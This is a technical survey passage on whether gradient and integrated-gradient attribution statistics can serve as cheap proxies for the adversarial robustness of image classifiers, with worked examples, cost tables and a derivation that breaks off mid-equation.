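# Input-gradient and integrated-gradient statistics as proxies for the adversarial robustness of neural networks

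## Adversarial robustness, attributions and what a proxy must do

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep its correct prediction when someone changes the input, within a stated limit, to make the model fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to see can turn a confident correct prediction into a confident wrong one. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. They usually measure robustness by attacking the model. A program searches for an adversarial example near each test image, and the evaluator counts the images for which it finds none. This is slow, and a failed search doesn't show whether no adversarial example exists nearby or the search was too weak to find one.

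A proxy, meaning a quantity that rises and falls with robustness but needs no attack to measure, would take less computation. Many candidates come from work on explaining predictions. An attribution gives each input feature (each pixel, say) a score for how much it contributed to the output, and many attribution methods compute these scores from the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Most attacks use the same kind of derivatives to determine which way to change the pixels. If those derivatives differ between robust and non-robust networks, computing a few of them might replace a long attack.

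### Threat models and robust accuracy

Robustness is always relative to a threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define this as the set of valid inputs $z$ with $d(x, z) \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original input, $d$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. An input $z$ in that set is adversarial if the correct class no longer has the highest logit (the score before the network turns scores into probabilities).

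The distance is usually an $\ell_p$ norm of the change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so limiting it still lets the attacker change the whole image a little. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the changed values and the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of the changes; both suit sparse attacks, which change a few pixels a lot. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ (eight steps on a pixel's 256-level scale), 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$.

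Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the threat model. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, treat it as a curve over all budgets:

$$\rho^\star(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{I}\big[\,\|\delta^\star(x)\|_p > \epsilon\,\big]$$

Here $\delta^\star(x)$ is the smallest change that makes the model misclassify $x$, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At $\epsilon = 0$ the curve gives clean accuracy, the accuracy on unchanged inputs.

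The choice of norm and budget affects robustness rankings more than a leaderboard suggests. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested, 17 moved by at least five places in the $\ell_2$ ranking as the budget varied. The model that ranked first under $\ell_\infty$ was in the bottom half under each of the other three norms. A proxy that gives each model a single number, regardless of norm or budget, produces only one ranking, so it cannot match all of these conflicting rankings.

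### Measuring by attack

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting at or near the original input, it repeats the step

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla_x L(x^{(k)})\big)$$

where $L$ is a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse, $\eta$ is the step size, and $P_S$ moves the result back inside the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the sign of the gradient takes the gradient's place. Each step costs one forward pass, which runs the network from input to output, and one backward pass, which carries derivatives from the output back to the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version, with a single step of size $\epsilon$.

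PGD can fail because of a badly chosen step size or loss, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adapt the step size automatically. One runs 100 iterations on the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other runs 100 iterations towards each of nine wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search with up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardized benchmark in the field, ranks models by this test.

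Even so, every attack result is an upper bound on robustness, because the distance an attack finds can only equal or exceed the true minimum. A successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, but an input that survives may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack. When Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published defences, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% against the targeted one. Results also depend on the software used. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best result of all the attacks tested, and the same adaptive PGD attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another.

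Occasionally a formal proof supplies the missing lower bound on robust accuracy. For one handwritten-digit classifier in the AutoAttack study, a proof guaranteed at least 93.32% robust accuracy and the measured accuracy under attack was 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) note in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that finding the exact nearest decision boundary of a piecewise-linear network is NP-hard. In practice, therefore, researchers judge a proxy against the results of a strong attack, and any errors in those results carry over to the judgment.

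Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still measure robustness with attacks, though they try to limit the computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a reduced AutoAttack to save computation and reports accuracies about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses FGSM and PGD instead because AutoAttack pushes nearly all models without adversarial training below 0.1 accuracy and so cannot rank them. Scionis and colleagues offer attack ensembles limited to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes and compare whole curves.

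The same search also serves to make models robust. Adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta, y;\theta)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\Delta$ for the permitted changes. In the recipe of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the trainer replaces each training input with an attacked version and then updates the network as usual. Most of the robust models in the later evidence come from some variant of this method, and "standard" models are those trained without it.

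### Input gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the vector of derivatives

$$\nabla_x F(x) = \left(\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_n}\right)$$

for a chosen output $F$. That output may be a logit, the loss, or the margin (the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit), and the choice changes the numbers. The cost is one forward and one backward pass.

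A gradient describes the function only in the immediate vicinity of $x$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ plainly accounts for the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), averages gradients along the straight path from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the input:

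$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In the example, with baseline 0, IG gives $x$ the full score of 1.

Software approximates the integral by a sum over $m$ points, each needing its own forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5%, and advised checking that the scores add up to the correct total. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) chose 128 points for AlexNet, an early image network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed IG exactly and found mean relative errors of 25 to 45% in the usual approximation. The 5% figure and these larger errors may both be right, because errors of opposite sign in individual pixels can cancel in the total.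 Checking the total can therefore miss errors that matter for a proxy built from the sizes of individual scores.

| Computation, per input | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| FGSM, with a check of the result | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| PGD, 20 steps, with a check | 21 | 20 | 41 |
| IG, 20 points | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| IG, 300 points | 300 | 300 | 600 |
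| AutoAttack, as Scionis and colleagues measured it | varies | varies | 183 to 7,566 |

The amount of computation AutoAttack needs varies so much because an input that falls to an early attack needs no further ones, so robust models take longer to test than fragile ones. The figure of 7,566 is for a model with 77.1% robust accuracy, and the figure of 183 is for a model with none. Compared with the higher figure, a single gradient reduces computation by a factor of several thousand. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) proposes a proxy of this sort, which uses one input gradient per model and image and no adversarial examples. IG with 300 points, however, takes as much computation as 300 steps of PGD, although its points are independent and can run in parallel, while PGD's steps must run one after another.

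### The hypothesis and where it came from

The idea behind all these proxies is that robust models have smaller, smoother and more stable attributions. This has some intuitive appeal, because if no small change to the input affects the output much, the derivatives should be small and should not vary abruptly.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed early on that a model trained to have "smooth input gradients with fewer extreme values" would be both easier to interpret and harder to attack. They reported support for this on three small datasets of digits and letters, against attacks that are weak by present standards. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks to be robust and then examined their loss gradients. These followed edges and other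 visible structure in the image, whereas those of standard networks looked like noise. The comparison was made by eye, and they called it exploratory. By 2019, as Wang and colleagues recount, other groups had reported that attributions in robust image models correspond more clearly to the parts of the image that matter.

A proxy requires that networks with tidy gradients be robust, which does not follow from the finding that robust networks tend to have tidy gradients. In the 2017 experiments, models trained by defensive distillation, a supposed defence, had loss gradients that were close to zero, yet they were fooled by adversarial examples made for other models. This is a case of gradient masking, where gradients are uninformative although adversarial inputs exist nearby. Wang and colleagues also separate prediction robustness, where the label stays the same throughout a neighbourhood,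 from attribution robustness, where the attribution stays similar. A model can have either without the other, so stable attributions do not establish that its predictions are robust.

### Three uses, three measures of success

People want proxies for different jobs, and success at one says little about the others.

**Ranking models.** Someone choosing among ten networks needs only their order. The usual scores are rank correlations between the proxy and robust accuracy under a reference attack. Spearman's coefficient correlates the two sets of ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ compares the models pair by pair: with $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ in opposite orders, $\tau = (C-D)/(C+D)$. Pairwise agreement is simply the share of pairs in the same order, $p = C/(C+D)$, so when there are no ties

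$$\tau = 2p - 1$$

Random ordering gives $p$ of about 0.5 and $\tau$ of about 0. An agreement of $p = 0.8$ is the same result as $\tau = 0.6$, although it sounds better.

A proxy's agreement score depends heavily on the mix of models. Suppose a pool holds five standard and five adversarially trained networks, and a proxy separates the two groups perfectly but orders models at random within each group. It gets all 25 mixed pairs right and about half of the other 20, for an agreement of 0.78, even though it cannot rank two robust models. RobustBench has the opposite bias because, as *VanillaBench* points out, it includes no standard models for comparison.

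**Ranking inputs within one model.** Here a proxy must identify which images are closest to a decision boundary, so that a system can flag fragile predictions. Kendall's $\tau$, now computed over images, again measures how well the proxy's ranking agrees with the ranking by smallest adversarial change. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) applies this test to the plain logit margin, which takes one forward pass to compute, and calls a model margin-consistent when the margin orders inputs exactly as their distance to the boundary does.

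**Estimating robust accuracy** is the most demanding job because the proxy must yield a number, such as 47%. The measure of success is calibration error, for instance the average absolute gap between predicted and measured robust accuracy on models not used to fit the prediction. A proxy can rank models well and still have a large calibration error. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025), which uses low-compute attacks on language models to predict the success of high-compute ones, illustrates the difference. Within one model family, direct prompting matched or beat the other low-compute attacks on rank correlation, but its linear correlation was lower than theirs, at only 0.62, because several models scored close to zero. Gradient statistics have the further problem that their units are arbitrary. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten leaves its decisions unchanged but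 makes the gradients of those logits ten times larger.

### The bar

For any of these uses, a proxy must do better than a short attack that takes the same compute, so a positive correlation is not enough. For the input gradient, the comparable attack is FGSM, which uses the same gradient and one more forward pass to check whether the step causes a misclassification. For IG with 50 points, it is a 50-step PGD attack, which is a serious test of many models. An attack also has the advantage that it can overstate robustness but never understate it, whereas a gradient statistic can err either way. Scionis and colleagues use this property of attacks to reject a weak defence early if its curve after 4,000 passes already lies below the full 12,000-pass curve of an established model, since further attacks can only lower it.

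A proxy also has to add to what evaluators already know, starting with clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in a simple setting high clean accuracy forces low robust accuracy, and *VanillaBench* finds that robust models still lose a substantial amount of clean accuracy, especially on harder datasets. The same pattern appears in the AutoAttack results for 25 CIFAR-10 defences at the 8/255 budget, where all seven models with clean accuracy above 89.9% had robust accuracy below 37%, and 15 of the other 18 were above 38%. A proxy that only detected the loss of clean accuracy would therefore seem to predict robustness well on these models. For ranking inputs, the corresponding baseline is the model's confidence or its logit margin. To show that the gradients add information, a study should compare models of similar clean accuracy and inputs of similar confidence, or show that the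 proxy improves a prediction that already uses both.

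## How the attribution statistics are defined and computed

An attribution map has one score for every pixel value, but a proxy must be a single number for a whole image or a whole model. Norms, total variation, stability, the Gini index, alignment and deletion curves are different ways to reduce attribution maps to such a number. Each formula leaves some settings unspecified, and those settings can change the result more than tenfold for the same network and image.

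A four-pixel example is small enough to check by hand. Take a greyscale image with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white),

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 \\ x_3 & x_4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a two-class model whose margin for the correct class is

$$f(x) = 4\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 0.75) - x_3 - 4x_4$$

The first term is a ReLU, the unit that makes most image networks nonlinear. It stays at zero until its input becomes positive. Here $x_1 + x_2 = 1.5$, so the unit is on and $f(x) = 3 - 0.5 - 0 = 2.5$. The probability of the correct class is $p = 1/(1+e^{-2.5}) = 0.924$. While the unit is on, the derivatives are simply the coefficients, so the input gradient is

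$$\nabla f(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ -1 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

### Output, label and averaging

The margin gradient has Euclidean length $\sqrt{16+16+1+16} = 7$. Differentiating the probability $p$ instead multiplies every entry by $p(1-p)$, which reduces the length to 0.49. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, multiplies the margin gradient by $-(1-p)$ and gives a length of 0.53. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the length of the margin gradient to 70 but reduces the length of the loss gradient to below $10^{-8}$, because $p$ is now almost exactly 1. A small loss gradient may therefore show only that the model is confident.

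With more than two classes, the loss gradient is a mixture,

$$\nabla L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,(\nabla z_j - \nabla z_y)$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$, $p_j$ its probability and $y$ the correct class. Rescaling the logits changes the weights $p_j$, so it can change the direction of the gradient as well as its length. The gradient of a single logit has a different weakness. As Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, the scores themselves need not say anything about the decision, whereas the differences between them do. Adding the same function of the input to every logit would alter each logit's gradient and leave every prediction as it was. The margin gradient avoids both problems.

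The choice of label matters for images that the model misclassifies. Etmann and colleagues differentiate the score of the predicted class, which requires no labels. But robust accuracy counts a misclassified image as a failure, while a statistic based on the predicted class treats it like any other image. If the average includes only correctly classified images, however, each model has its own test set. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, used 1,735 images that all four of their networks classified correctly. This makes the comparison fair but drops the harder images.

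The size of an input gradient depends on the pixel scale. If preprocessing divides pixel values by 0.25, the gradient with respect to the preprocessed image is a quarter of the gradient with respect to the original. If the baseline is preprocessed the same way, IG values don't change, because the difference between input and baseline becomes four times as large and cancels the change in the gradient.

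The last step is to summarise the per-image values in one number. Etmann and colleagues use medians because outliers distorted their means. If nine images have a norm of 1 and one has a norm of 100, the mean is 10.9 and the median is 1. The median is less sensitive to outliers, but it would also be 1 if the tenth image had a norm of 1, so it can hide a minority of very fragile inputs. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) ask authors to report the differentiated output, the baseline, the number of integration steps, and whether they took absolute values of the map or clipped, smoothed or normalised it. Readers need this information to compare published values.

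### Attribution norms

For an attribution vector $a$ with $n$ entries, the three usual norms are

$$\|a\|_1 = \sum_i |a_i|, \qquad \|a\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}, \qquad \|a\|_\infty = \max_i |a_i|$$

and a model's score is the mean or median over test images. The gradient in the example has norms of 13, 7 and 4. Many small scores can add up to a large $\ell_1$ norm, while the $\ell_\infty$ norm depends on one pixel only. The $\ell_1$ norm can be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times the $\ell_2$ norm, a factor of about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 values, so norms from networks with different input resolutions are not comparable. Normalising each map by its own $\ell_1$ norm, a common step before display, sets every $\ell_1$ norm to 1 and destroys the statistic.

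IG takes more work. With a black baseline, the path to the image consists of the points $\alpha x$, and the ReLU turns on when $1.5\alpha > 0.75$, that is, for $\alpha$ above 0.5. The derivative for each top pixel is therefore 0 on the first half of the path and 4 on the second, an average of 2. Multiplying the average derivatives by the pixel values gives

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \times 2 & 0.5 \times 2 \\ 0.5 \times (-1) & 0 \times (-4) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

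with norms of 3.5, 2.29 and 2. The fourth pixel gets a score of zero because it is already black, yet brightening it lowers the margin as fast as darkening the first pixel does. An attacker would use both. IG with a black baseline has this blind spot at every black pixel.

The number of integration points also changes the result. With one point, placed at the image itself, the approximation is gradient times input, and the scores add up to 5.5 instead of the correct 2.5. Five evenly spaced points give 3.1, and 20 happen to give exactly 2.5. Real networks bend in many more places and can need more points. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

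Replacing the black baseline with mid-grey (every pixel at 0.5) gives a different picture of the same prediction:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{\text{grey}}(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now the black pixel ties for the highest score and the two grey pixels score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gets a near-zero score from the model, such as a black image. They warn that a near-zero score alone isn't enough, because an adversarial example can also have one and would leave artefacts in the attribution if used as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey, however, call a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image. For a proxy, it matters most that all models share one baseline, and it would be sensible to check whether a different baseline changes their ranking.

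### Completeness ties the IG norm to confidence

The completeness of IG has a consequence for anyone who uses IG norms as a proxy. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive scores and $Q$ the total size of the negative ones. Completeness makes $P - Q$ equal to $f(x) - f(x')$, the score gap between the image and the baseline $x'$, while the $\ell_1$ norm is $P + Q$. Therefore

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x)\|_1 = |f(x) - f(x')| + 2\min(P, Q) \;\ge\; |f(x) - f(x')|$$

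In the example, $P = 3$ and $Q = 0.5$, so the score gap is 2.5 and the norm is $2.5 + 2 \times 0.5 = 3.5$. The score gap makes up more than two thirds of the norm and can be computed with two forward passes and no gradients.

When $f$ is the margin, the gap grows with the model's confidence in the image, so the $\ell_1$ norm of IG partly measures confidence. If the margin grows while the gradient stays the same, the decision boundary moves farther away but the IG norm rises, even though robust models are supposed to have small attributions. Within one model, the inputs with larger IG norms may well be the more robust ones. Between models, the one with smaller logits will tend to have the smaller IG norm, whether or not it is more robust.

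For one-layer models the link is exact. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, consider models of the form $F(x) = A(\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $w$ is a weight vector and $A$ any differentiable function, and prove that

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = \big[F(x) - F(x')\big]\,\frac{(x - x') \odot w}{\langle x - x', w\rangle}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The fraction depends only on the weights and the two images. Changing $A$ changes the IG norm only through the score gap, in strict proportion.

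The bound is much weaker for the other norms, at $|f(x)-f(x')|/\sqrt{n}$ for $\ell_2$ and $|f(x)-f(x')|/n$ for $\ell_\infty$. If $f$ is a probability, the gap cannot exceed 1, and every confident prediction with a near-zero baseline score has an $\ell_1$ norm of roughly 1 or more. Averaging over random baselines does not remove the effect, because the attributions then sum to $f(x)$ minus the mean baseline score, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives. Dividing the $\ell_1$ norm by the gap measures how much positive and negative evidence cancels, but the ratio, which is 1.4 in the example, is unstable when the gap is near zero. It is safer to report how well the gap alone predicts robustness and then measure how much the norm improves the prediction.

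### Smoothness and concentration

Total variation measures how abruptly a map changes from one pixel to the next. With $a_{i,j}$ the score in row $i$ and column $j$,

$$\mathrm{TV}(a) = \sum_{i,j} |a_{i+1,j} - a_{i,j}| + |a_{i,j+1} - a_{i,j}|$$

where the sum runs over all pairs of vertical and horizontal neighbours. A 2 by 2 image has four such pairs. For the gradient map the differences are 0 and 3 within the rows and 5 and 8 within the columns, so the total variation is 16. Taking absolute values first, as many saliency maps do, removes the jumps between positive and negative scores and reduces it to 6. For the IG map the total is 5 with signs and 4 without. Colour images need one more decision: whether to add up the channels before or after taking differences.

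Doubling a map doubles its total variation, so the raw value partly reflects the map's norm. Dividing by the $\ell_1$ norm removes the effect of scale. In the example, the gradient map is about three times as rough as the IG map before the division (16 against 5) but slightly smoother after it (1.23 against 1.43). There is also some doubt about whether lower or higher total variation should count as good. Tsipras and colleagues found that the loss gradients of robust networks follow the edges in the image, and a map with sharp edges does not have especially low total variation.

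The Gini index describes how unevenly the attribution is spread. Economists use it for the inequality of wealth. Sort the absolute scores from smallest, $c_{(1)}$, to largest, $c_{(n)}$. Then, as *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) writes it out,

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\|c\|_1}\cdot\frac{n - k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n}$$

The Gini index $G$ is 0 when all scores are equal and $1 - 1/n$ when one pixel has all the weight. The IG map's sorted scores are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, which give $G = 0.46$ out of a possible 0.75. The gradient map, with sizes 1, 4, 4 and 4, is much more even, with $G = 0.17$. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) set six criteria for sparsity measures. Of the measures it compared, only the Gini index met all six, though the Hoyer measure also did when the number of entries was fixed.

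Chalasani and colleagues apply the index to absolute IG scores and average it over the test set. They report differences from a normally trained network instead of raw values, because some datasets produce concentrated maps whatever the network has learned. For example, most of a handwritten-digit image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels always get an IG score of zero. The index also doesn't depend on position, so shuffling the pixels of a map leaves it unchanged, while total variation may change completely.

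Another measure of spread is the Shannon entropy of the features' shares of the attribution, used in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026). It ranges from 0, when one feature has all the attribution, to $\ln n$, when the attribution is spread evenly over $n$ features. Work on Android malware detectors uses evenness measures, which also rise as the attribution spreads out.

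### Stability

For stability, the evaluator compares the attribution at an image with the attributions at nearby inputs. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|a(x') - a(x)\|$$

where $x'$ is now any input within distance $r$. Low values mean a stable map. Nobody can check every neighbour, so software samples $N$ of them. The procedure in *DocXEval* (2026) adds uniform noise between $-r$ and $r$, recomputes the attribution each time and keeps the largest change; average sensitivity takes the mean instead. The average can look acceptable when one neighbour has a completely different map. The sampled maximum has its own defect, because it can only rise as $N$ grows and random noise seldom hits the worst direction in thousands of dimensions. It overstates stability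 in the same way that a weak attack overstates robustness.

A deliberate search can find nearby inputs whose attribution maps differ more from the original's. *FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) follows gradients to maximise this difference and accepts only inputs that keep the predicted class. This requires differentiating the attribution. A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear region, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and *FAR* therefore replaces the ReLU with a smooth function during the search. How closely that function follows the ReLU significantly affected the paper's estimates of stability.

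Dividing each change in the attribution by the distance to the neighbour gives a local Lipschitz constant. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity because the Lipschitz constant can be infinite for ReLU gradients, which jump at the border between two regions. Relative input stability and relative output stability compare relative changes in the attribution with relative changes in the input and output, respectively.

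All of these distances depend on the scale of the attributions, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that sensitivities are hard to compare when attributions differ in range or magnitude. Rank correlation between the two maps, or the overlap between their highest-scoring pixels, avoids this problem but discards the magnitudes. Sensitivity also depends on the attribution method. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues lowered the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 without changing the network, by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input (SmoothGrad). They also point out that a constant map has a perfect sensitivity of zero, even if it is meaningless.

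The four-pixel model shows that a stable gradient map does not guarantee a stable prediction. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.2, the top pixels still add up to at least 1.1, so the ReLU stays on and the gradient is the same at every allowed input. The gradient's max-sensitivity is therefore zero. But lowering both top pixels by 0.2 and raising both bottom pixels by 0.2 reduces the margin from 2.5 to $-0.1$, which flips the prediction.

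IG does register this change. Applying completeness at both inputs, with one fixed baseline $b$, gives

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x', b) - \mathrm{IG}(x, b)\|_1 \ge |f(x') - f(x)|$$

and in the example both sides are 2.6. An IG map that stays the same in $\ell_1$ norm across a whole neighbourhood therefore implies a score that stays the same too, which is not true of the plain gradient. The implication holds only for the true maximum over the neighbourhood, and a random sample may miss it.

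Stability also requires the most computation of these statistics, because it needs $N + 1$ attributions per image. With 50 neighbours and 50 integration points, that is 2,550 gradient computations, enough for a PGD attack of about 2,550 steps.

### Alignment

Alignment measures how closely the gradient resembles the image. Etmann and colleagues define it, for the score $\Psi$ of the predicted class, as

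$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|_2}$$

The alignment is the length of the image's projection onto the gradient direction. Computing it takes one gradient evaluation. Etmann and colleagues also give a version that uses the margin to the nearest competing class. In the example, with $f$ as the score, the inner product is $4 + 2 - 0.5 + 0 = 5.5$ and the alignment is $5.5/7 = 0.79$.

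Dividing by the gradient's length makes the alignment unaffected by rescaling the logits, a clear advantage over the norms. The alignment still depends on the image's length, so doubling every pixel value doubles the alignment if the gradient keeps its direction. Dividing by $\|x\|_2$ as well gives the cosine similarity, which is 0.64 in this example.

Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that alignment depends on how the image is represented. Many pipelines subtract a constant from every pixel. Subtracting 0.5 and adjusting the model to compute the same function leaves the gradient unchanged but reduces the alignment from 0.79 to 0.57. A pixel with a value of zero contributes nothing to the inner product, whatever its gradient, but a nonzero gradient there still increases the denominator. In the original representation, this applies to $x_4$, the pixel that an attacker would most like to brighten.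 Later studies that rank image models use a related score, structural gradient alignment.

For comparison, Etmann and colleagues also compute a linearised robustness. They divide the margin over each other class by the length of that margin's gradient and take the smallest result. With $n$ classes this takes $n$ gradients per image, or 1,000 for ImageNet, a photograph dataset with 1,000 classes. The example has one competing class, so the value is $2.5/7 = 0.36$. This is also the exact $\ell_2$ distance to the decision boundary, because the model is linear up to that distance. The alignment is more than twice as large, entirely because of the offset of 0.75 inside the ReLU.

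### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced deletion and insertion curves in *RISE* to evaluate attribution methods. For deletion, the evaluator removes pixels in order from highest to lowest attribution and records the class probability after each step. Deletion AUC is the area under the curve of class probability against the share of pixels removed. A low area means the probability dropped sharply early on, which Petsiuk and colleagues take as a sign that the attribution map ranked the important pixels highly. For insertion, the evaluator adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred canvas, and a high area indicates a better map.

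Using IG with a black baseline, the order in the example is $x_1, x_2, x_4, x_3$. Removal here means setting a pixel to black.

| Removed so far | Margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.5 | 0.924 |
| $x_1$ | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_4$ | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| all four | 0 | 0.500 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.461. Ranking by absolute attribution swaps the last two pixels and gives 0.492. Replacing pixels with mid-grey instead of black gives 0.495, but changes the shape of the curve more than its area. The probability falls only to 0.622 after the first removal, and drops to 0.182 when $x_4$ turns from black to grey. Multiplying the logits by ten leaves the order of the pixels unchanged but lowers the area to 0.193, because the probabilities move towards 0 and 1.

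Petsiuk and colleagues chose a constant fill for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. They chose a blurred canvas for insertion because a classifier may mistake an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from the real one. It also notes that deletion gives better scores to sharply focused maps and insertion to spread-out ones. A robust network with more concentrated attributions could therefore get a better deletion score simply because of the shape of its maps.

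*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses both scores to compare attribution methods on large image models, keeping the network fixed. When the scores serve as a robustness proxy, the attribution method is fixed and the network varies, so the area depends on the quality of the map, the network's confidence and its response to blacked-out pixels all at once. Computing the area takes one attribution, plus one forward pass for each removal step, so evaluators usually remove pixels in groups, and the group size should also be reported.

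In the table below, a gradient pass is one forward and one backward pass, $m$ is the number of IG points, and $N$ is the number of sampled neighbours. The third column applies when the evaluator differentiates a logit or the margin and multiplies all logits by a constant $c > 0$.

| Statistic | What it leaves out | Does rescaling the logits change it? | Gradient passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
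| Gradient norm | the size of the margin; any bend in the function away from $x$ | yes, by a factor of $c$ | 1 |
| IG norm | pixels equal to the baseline; the function off the path | yes, by a factor of $c$ | $m$ |
| Total variation | the overall level of the map; links between distant pixels | yes, by a factor of $c$, unless normalised | 1, or $m$ with IG |
| Max- or average sensitivity | the size of the map itself; whether the prediction changes | yes, by a factor of $c$; no with rank correlation | $N+1$, or $(N+1)m$ with IG |
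| Gini index | sign, position and total size of the scores | no | 1, or $m$ with IG |
| Alignment | the gradient's length; the margin; zero-valued pixels, except in the denominator | no | 1 |
| Deletion and insertion AUC | everything about the scores except their order | yes, and not in proportion | 1, or $m$ with IG, plus one forward pass per step |

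## Theory: what gradients can and cannot say about robustness

In the four-pixel example, dividing the margin by the length of its gradient gave the exact distance to the decision boundary, 0.36. The same division estimates this distance for any differentiable network. Theory can explain when the estimate is accurate, why it fails, and how the other gradient statistics relate to it.

### The first-order estimate

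Let $f(x)$ be the margin, which is positive as long as the prediction is correct. An attacker adds a change $\delta$ and succeeds once $f(x+\delta) \le 0$. For a small change,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \langle \nabla f(x), \delta\rangle$$

so the attacker wants the inner product to be as negative as possible. Hölder's inequality limits how far it can go:

$$|\langle \nabla f(x), \delta\rangle| \le \|\nabla f(x)\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

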